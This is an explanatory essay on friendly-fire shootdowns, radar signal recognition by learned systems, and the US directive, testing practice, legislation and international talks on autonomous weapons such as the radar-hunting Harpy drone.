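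USS Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the operators on duty didn't know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share positions, had also failed repeatedly. Until shortly before the launches, the ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

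Coordination was also poor. The *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the group hadn't sent its air-defence plan to every unit. Observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, so the returning jets appeared as "unknown". The officer overseeing the battle didn't give the order to cease fire until almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

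Navy investigators blamed the commanding officer most. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy later found that the software problem behind the IFF faults also affected other ships. Since the shootdown, it has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in the Aegis system.

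### Shootdowns in 2026

Two more cases in 2026 have no full public explanation yet. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March, early in the war with Iran. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that US Central Command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting".

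That phrase doesn't establish that a sensor or recognition system made a mistake. The Pentagon has adopted it as the general replacement for "friendly fire", according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. A full investigation is still under way.

Early official accounts can also be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first said Iran Air 655 was diving and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty's team found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

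### Missing replies, old settings and misplaced trust

A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. How much weaker depends on how well the equipment is working. Suppose the odds that an approaching object is hostile are 1 to 20 before any IFF check, and that hostile objects never reply. If 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds by 100, giving an 83% chance that the object is hostile. If faults prevent half of friendly aircraft from replying, a missing reply only doubles the odds, and the chance is 9%.

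These figures are invented, but they show why an undetected IFF fault is dangerous. The *Gettysburg*'s operators assumed their IFF equipment was working when they interpreted a missing reply, and the Patriot crew couldn't know that the Tornado's IFF wasn't working. A network trained on recordings made with working IFF would make the same mistake.

Settings from another place or purpose contributed to three of the accidents. The *Vincennes* operator's equipment was still set to receive signals from near the airport, the Patriot's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and the Iranian unit was using the wrong direction for north. All were easy to correct once someone noticed them. A learned detector has a similar fault if its detection threshold was set in a different sea state.

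The Patriot crew trusted a computer's wrong classification, and the *Gettysburg*'s officers trusted faulty equipment. On the *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air 655, people trusted one another's spoken reports over a computer that was right. Over-reliance on automation therefore describes the Patriot case and part of the *Gettysburg* case well, but the *Vincennes* case was close to the opposite.

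### Would better recognition have prevented them?

The Tornado case gives the best support for better recognition, because the system itself mislabelled the aircraft. A jet is several times as long as an anti-radiation missile, so a radar that could measure size might have told them apart. But narrower criteria, loaded identification codes or a short delay might also have saved the aircraft without a new kind of recogniser. The case is also the best evidence that a system that reports higher confidence can be dangerous, because a crew trained to trust it would have had even less reason to hesitate if the screen had shown "missile, 98%".

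Better recognition might also have saved Flight 752, because misalignment doesn't change the echo a unit receives from an airliner. It is unclear how well the existing equipment could tell targets apart. The Canadian report says that a properly used unit in good condition should allow an operator to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but that the system can't easily do so by itself. A network that used direction as a clue could have done worse, because the false bearing would have made it more likely to classify the airliner as a missile. Closing the airspace would have protected the flight whatever the equipment could recognise.

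A system for recognising radar emissions could not have helped the *Vincennes*, because the ship picked up none from the airliner. A system that recognised aircraft by their echoes might have helped if it had positively identified an airliner. A result of "unknown" would not have been enough, since the crew treated unknown aircraft from Iran as hostile. If the system had also used IFF codes, the stray reply could have led it to misidentify the airliner with high confidence. Sorting errors in radar warning receivers cause a similar problem, because a better classifier can't help if it receives another emitter's pulses.

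The *Vincennes* crew also had the correct altitude on a screen and didn't use it. Crowe recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and the Pentagon ordered changes to the cruisers' displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. More trust in the machine would have helped here, which suggests that a more confident machine would not have made every accident worse.

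The *Gettysburg* case mainly supports the view that procedure was at fault, because investigators found that the captain already had enough information to hold fire. A recogniser that used only the radar echo would still have been a useful check on the faulty IFF, but someone would have had to act on its output within seconds.

Together, the four cases support the procedural explanation more strongly. Each involved at least one failure that better recognition wouldn't have corrected, and in each a cheaper safeguard was available. Better recognition could plausibly have prevented at least two of the accidents, the Tornado and Flight 752 shootdowns, if the machine didn't depend on the same faulty information as the crew.

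### What four disasters can't establish

Governments open inquiries after shootdowns, but not when a crew corrects a false label in time, so these cases can't show how often labels are wrong or how often human checks work. In 1988, airlines made more than 1,000 flights a week in the Persian Gulf, and nobody counted how many of them warships briefly mistook for threats. The cases also can't show how a machine-learning recogniser would have performed, because nobody has run one on the original radar data.

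Inquiries into mistaken shootdowns also don't cover the opposite error, failing to fire on a real attacker. An Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with missiles in May 1987, and the Navy then clarified that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. The memory of that attack contributed to the *Vincennes* captain's decision to fire on Iran Air 655 a year later. A designer who studied only Iran Air 655 would make a system slower to call an aircraft hostile, and one who studied only the *Stark* would make it quicker.

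## Testing, law and human control

In all four shootdowns a person decided to fire. Armed forces also have weapons that select their targets after launch, some by recognising a radar's signal. The United States has published detailed rules for such weapons, which have become the usual starting point for debate elsewhere.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a policy, not a law. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A type of target, such as a model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group, and by the same logic neither does a model of radar.

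The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

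The requirement applies to design, training and planning. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request input from an operator. Its controls must clearly show what it is doing and how to switch it off. Operators must learn its limits and what an enemy might do to it.

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval, each by three senior officials. Before formal development, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they check the test results and a full legal review. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its input data or the way crews use it.

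Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these approvals but must still be tested. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage equipment and not people. Another covers systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which probably includes many automatic jammers. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals for urgent military need.

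As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year. The 2023 text was still the latest version that summer, and the update may change some of its details.

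This system is hard to apply to learned recognisers. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but the directive also requires that engineers can reprogram it quickly. A unit might retrain a weapon's recogniser overnight to add a radar that the enemy has just introduced. This changes the list of targets and the network's parameters, which can alter how it classifies signals it recognised correctly the day before. The directive does not specify whether such a change is substantial. If it is, the review could remove most of the speed that made a learned system attractive.

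### A weapon that hunts radars

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead. Its crew launches it from the ground towards a chosen area, where it circles and listens for radars. When it receives a signal that fits its target descriptions, it dives on the source. The design predates modern neural networks, but a learned recogniser could do the signal matching.

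Before a Harpy is launched, analysts decide which radars belong on its target list. A commander decides that an enemy radar is probably in the area, sets the boundaries and the time, and accepts the risk to anything else that transmits there. After launch, nobody looks at the object it finds. The same company's later Harop carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can look at the target and call off the dive.

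Under the American definitions, the same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. It is semi-autonomous if the crew has located one radar and launches the weapon so that its seeker will probably find only that radar. It is autonomous if the crew sends it to search an area for any radar of a certain type. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons that could act autonomously are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine. A change of tactics could therefore make such a weapon autonomous without any change to its software, although the directive forbids commanders to do this without approval.

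A recognised signal is good evidence of the kind of transmitter that sent it. It is weaker evidence that the transmitter is a military target:

- Some radars have both military and civilian users. A navigation radar near 9.4 gigahertz may be on a warship, a ferry or a trawler. A radar that guides missiles has almost no civilian use, so its signal is much stronger evidence.
- Both sides may own the same model. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both operate Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems.
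- The signal carries no information about the surroundings. A radar parked beside a clinic transmits the same pulses as one in an empty field.
- An enemy can set up a cheap transmitter that copies a real radar, and can put it anywhere.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the commander's choice of area. Suppose a district contains one enemy radar and 30 civilian ones. The enemy radar has a 50% chance of transmitting while the weapon is overhead, and the recogniser identifies it 90% of the time when it does, so the weapon finds it 45% of the time. The recogniser has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each civilian radar for the target, so the chance that it mistakes at least one of the 30 is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. If the recogniser identifies both the enemy radar and a civilian one as targets, assume the weapon is equally likely to attack either.

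About one attack in five then hits a civilian radar, even though the recogniser correctly classifies 99.5% of civilian signals. In an area with only two civilian radars, about one attack in 60 does. If the enemy crew learns that the weapon is overhead and switches its radar off, every attack that still happens hits a civilian radar.

### Long accepted, or in need of limits?

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian objects. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a military target as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept the duty to distinguish as customary law.

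For weapons that home in on emitters, the distinction between objects that are military by nature and those that are military by use matters most. A missile-guidance radar is military by nature, so its signal is strong evidence that the target is lawful. An airport radar becomes a military target only through its use, for example if it feeds an air-defence network, and its pulses don't show where its data go.

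Those who see these weapons as long accepted can point out that American aircraft fired radar-homing missiles in Vietnam in the 1960s and that many air forces have used them since. The targets are machines, although their crews are usually nearby. The law places its duties on the people who plan an attack, and they can judge a class of targets in a given place before launch. The alternative is often to send a pilot within range of the missiles that the radar guides. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that waiting also has disadvantages, because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement.

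The comparison with older missiles is weaker than it looks, because a pilot who fires one has usually just received the radar's signal and knows roughly where the radar is. A loitering weapon may detect a transmitter that nobody knew about at launch, perhaps hours after the commander last had accurate information about the area.

Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons object mainly to the gap between human judgment and the attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the revised American directive with improving some design and review requirements, but criticised its waivers and the ambiguity of its key terms. It reported that dozens of countries were interested in a treaty to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed narrower limits in 2021. For weapons that attack objects, it would restrict targets to objects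 that are military by nature, limit how long and over how wide an area the weapons may operate, and keep them away from civilians.

A Harpy could meet those conditions if it searched an empty stretch of sea for missile-guidance radars for half an hour, but not if it searched a port city for navigation radars all afternoon. So the two sides disagree less about the Harpy itself than about whether choosing a type of signal, an area and a time amounts to judging an attack. In the worked example it did, since the choice of area cut the share of wrong attacks more than tenfold. But the commander could only make that judgment well by knowing how many civilian radars were in the area and how often the recogniser mistook them for the target.

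Lawyers who review a new weapon need the same numbers. Article 36 of the protocol requires its members to decide whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, and the American directive requires a legal review as a matter of policy. Neither sets a maximum error rate. A reviewer has to ask whether crews can direct the weapon at a specific military target. With a learned recogniser, they may be able to do so over open water but not near a harbour. A useful review would therefore approve the weapon for stated conditions, and reviewers would have to repeat it when engineers retrain the network.

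### The same recogniser in four uses

Most recognisers don't trigger an attack. The same answer, "missile radar ahead", can have very different consequences depending on what it is connected to.

| Use | Result of a false recognition | Who can still correct it | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to a pilot | A needless manoeuvre, and less trust in the next warning | The pilot | Probably outside it, unless the warning also feeds a weapon |
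| Automatic jamming | Interference with a harmless radar, and a signal that reveals the aircraft | The crew, after the jamming starts | If it counts as a weapon, exempt from senior approval but not from testing |
| Cue to a missile battery | The crew may fire at a friendly or civilian aircraft | The crew, if it has time and other evidence | Semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target |
| Attack by the weapon itself | Destruction of the wrong transmitter and harm to people nearby | Nobody, unless the weapon has a data link | Two rounds of senior approval, unless an exemption applies |

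Decision theory gives a simple rule for how confident a recogniser should be before anyone acts on its answer. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, M the harm from ignoring a real threat and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is better when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a missile radar is 99 times worse than a needless manoeuvre, a warning receiver should alert the pilot at any probability above 1%. For a loitering weapon that hunts radars, the harms are reversed, because a missed radar is often still there the next day but a mistaken strike on a ferry can't be undone. If the mistaken strike is 99 times worse than a missed radar, the weapon should attack only when the probability is above 99%. The warning receiver's threshold would therefore be reckless in the weapon, even if both used the same network.

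The missile battery is the hardest case because either error can kill people. If F and M are about equal, the crew should act once the probability reaches about 50%, and at that threshold even a well-calibrated recogniser is wrong about half the time. Extra time or a second source of evidence would help the crew more than a small improvement in the recogniser. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no working second source.

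The rule also works only if the recogniser's probabilities are accurate, and networks are often overconfident.

Bondar and Mande argue that the boundary between cueing a target and attacking it is shifting. Software now combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, and they expect it soon to do this without an operator. They want the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include such software, although their main aim is to speed up the software's adoption. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover a learned signal recogniser on a surveillance aircraft, even though the recogniser could fill a strike list with emitters. The missile that flies to those positions counts as semi-autonomous.

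### How to test a system that learned its rules

The directive sets general testing requirements for AI but, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, doesn't cover specific testing protocols. Testers must examine AI under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must confirm that engineers can reprogram the algorithms quickly on new data, and check that safety features still work after a change. The directive gives no error rates, but it assigns the Pentagon's research and engineering office to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

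Neural networks are harder to test than ordinary equipment because engineers cannot reliably predict how they will behave between the tested points. An ordinary radar that detects an aircraft at 50 and 100 kilometres will almost certainly detect it at 75 in the same conditions, because the echo changes smoothly with distance. Networks that recognised vehicles in radar images almost perfectly were mostly wrong when the scene changed. A small, calculated change to a signal can also make a network give a different answer, even when noise of the same strength does not.

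Testers also need many trials to establish a low error rate. If a recogniser mislabels civilian radars with probability q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 1,000, testers would see no errors in 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time, so they need about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A hundred trials without an error would show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

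Those 3,000 trials cover one set of conditions. Twenty types of civilian radar, five signal strengths, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of jamming make 1,200 combinations, which would need 3.6 million trials at 3,000 each. The trials also have to be independent, because testing on 3,000 pulses from one ship's radar gives very little evidence about performance on another ship's. Nobody can fly that many tests, so most of them have to use simulations or recordings, and the results are then only as good as the simulated signals.

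In February 2025 the Pentagon published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. Developmental tests are the ones that engineers run while they can still change the design, and they matter more for learned systems because each retraining produces, in effect, a new design. For a signal recogniser, the laboratory evidence suggests several precautions:

- Keep whole transmitters, sites and days out of the training data. Random splits let a network score well by recognising the device or the background.
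- Include emitters that the network has never met, and count how often it gives them a familiar name.
- Have a team that knows how the recogniser works try to deceive it, with transmitted signals and not only altered files.
- Report errors separately for each condition, and work out the expected false alarms from a realistic mixture of signals.
- Test the crew and the recogniser together, with the time pressure and the faulty equipment that crews meet in practice.
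- Run all the old tests again after every retraining, since a network can lose an ability while it gains another.

Testing has to continue after the system enters service, because the signals around it keep changing. The directive requires monitoring for this reason. Methods that estimate a detector's errors without labels could help, but the published ones only work if the share of targets stays roughly constant.

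### Ranges, emulators and a smaller test office

The requirement to test against realistic adversaries is hard to meet while test ranges lack modern threats, as DOT&E found with the F-15's electronic warfare suite. Ranges represent enemy radars with emulators, which are transmitters that imitate known waveforms. To test a conventional receiver, an emulator only has to match the parameters in the threat library, but a learned recogniser may learn the emulator's own quirks, as Vedula and colleagues warned. Testers can't measure this effect without recordings of the real radar.

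Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. It also gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Most published recognisers have not met that standard, and the range would need unfamiliar signals as well as known threats to test for it.

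Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, its operational test office, DOT&E, oversees standards for realistic operational tests of these weapons, approves test plans for major programmes, and sets rules for collecting data once a weapon is in service. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's budget by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

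The effect on testing quality is still hard to measure. In its report for fiscal year 2025, the office still openly criticised individual programmes, including the Army's test plan for its new Sentinel radar. But its staff of 46 must cover every major weapon the Pentagon buys, and few specialists understand both radar and machine learning. Any loss is more likely to come in the early work, when testers can still persuade programme managers to collect the right data.

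### What outsiders can check

Armed forces have good reasons to keep error rates secret. An enemy who knew that a receiver often misses a certain radar mode would use that mode. Signal recordings are sensitive too, because they reveal which signals a service can intercept and where it was listening.

Secrecy also prevents the outside checks that found many of the problems in public research. Outsiders discovered the faults in the RadioML data and the background clues in MSTAR because anyone could download the files, but they cannot examine a military threat library or the network trained on it. Buyers, allied governments and journalists have to rely on the maker's announcements and the unclassified summary of a test report, which usually leaves out the error rates.

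The Pentagon has been reluctant to say even which weapons go through its review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that officials had also declined to tell campaigners how the Pentagon had used the process in the past. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

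Members of Congress can see more. DOT&E sends them classified reports, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, can examine secret programmes and publish a shortened version of its findings. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. A provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI legislation would have the Pentagon notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving a weapon's review, giving the reason and expected duration. The committees would then know that officials had skipped a review, but not how well the weapon works.

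In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026). Liang reports that the draft would turn the review process into law and spell out human judgment in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic it uses to select targets. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

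The repository could be the most useful part for measuring errors, because it could count false labels that crews correct in time, which accident inquiries miss. But it would depend on crews noticing and reporting mistakes, and on receivers recording what they picked up. The same draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would rely on DOT&E, the office facing the budget cut, for testing. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang judged the draft's path through Congress uncertain.

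The US government published the test waveforms, signal strength and required detection rate for the coastal sensors that detect Navy radars in the shared 3.5 GHz band. Armed forces could similarly publish how they divide test data, which kinds of civilian signal they include and the false-recognition rate a weapon must stay below, while keeping the results for each enemy radar secret. An opponent would then learn the minimum standard but not the weapon's weak points.

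### Britain's policy and the Geneva talks

British policy uses different words for a similar idea. According to a comparison of national standards on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the British military's AI rules, Joint Service Publication 936, require "appropriate human oversight". The wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Control" sounds stricter than the American "judgment", but "context-appropriate" leaves room to interpret the two standards similarly. A British commander could argue that choosing the area, the time and the type of radar was appropriate involvement for an emitter-homing weapon at sea, while a critic could cite the same phrase to argue against using it near a port.

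International rules have developed slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, mostly in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement to the group urging it to move on to negotiations.

The group's mandate, which ran to the convention's 2026 review conference, was to draw up elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be a binding treaty or something weaker. In November 2026 governments in Geneva decided to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The United States has generally preferred non-binding commitments.

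The effect of those rules on radar-hunting weapons will depend largely on how they define human control. If a person has to approve each target, a Harpy sent to search an area would break the rules, but a Harop whose operator checks the camera picture could comply. If limits on target type, area and time count as control, the Harpy could remain legal in some places, and states would have to agree on how large an area a weapon may search and for how long.
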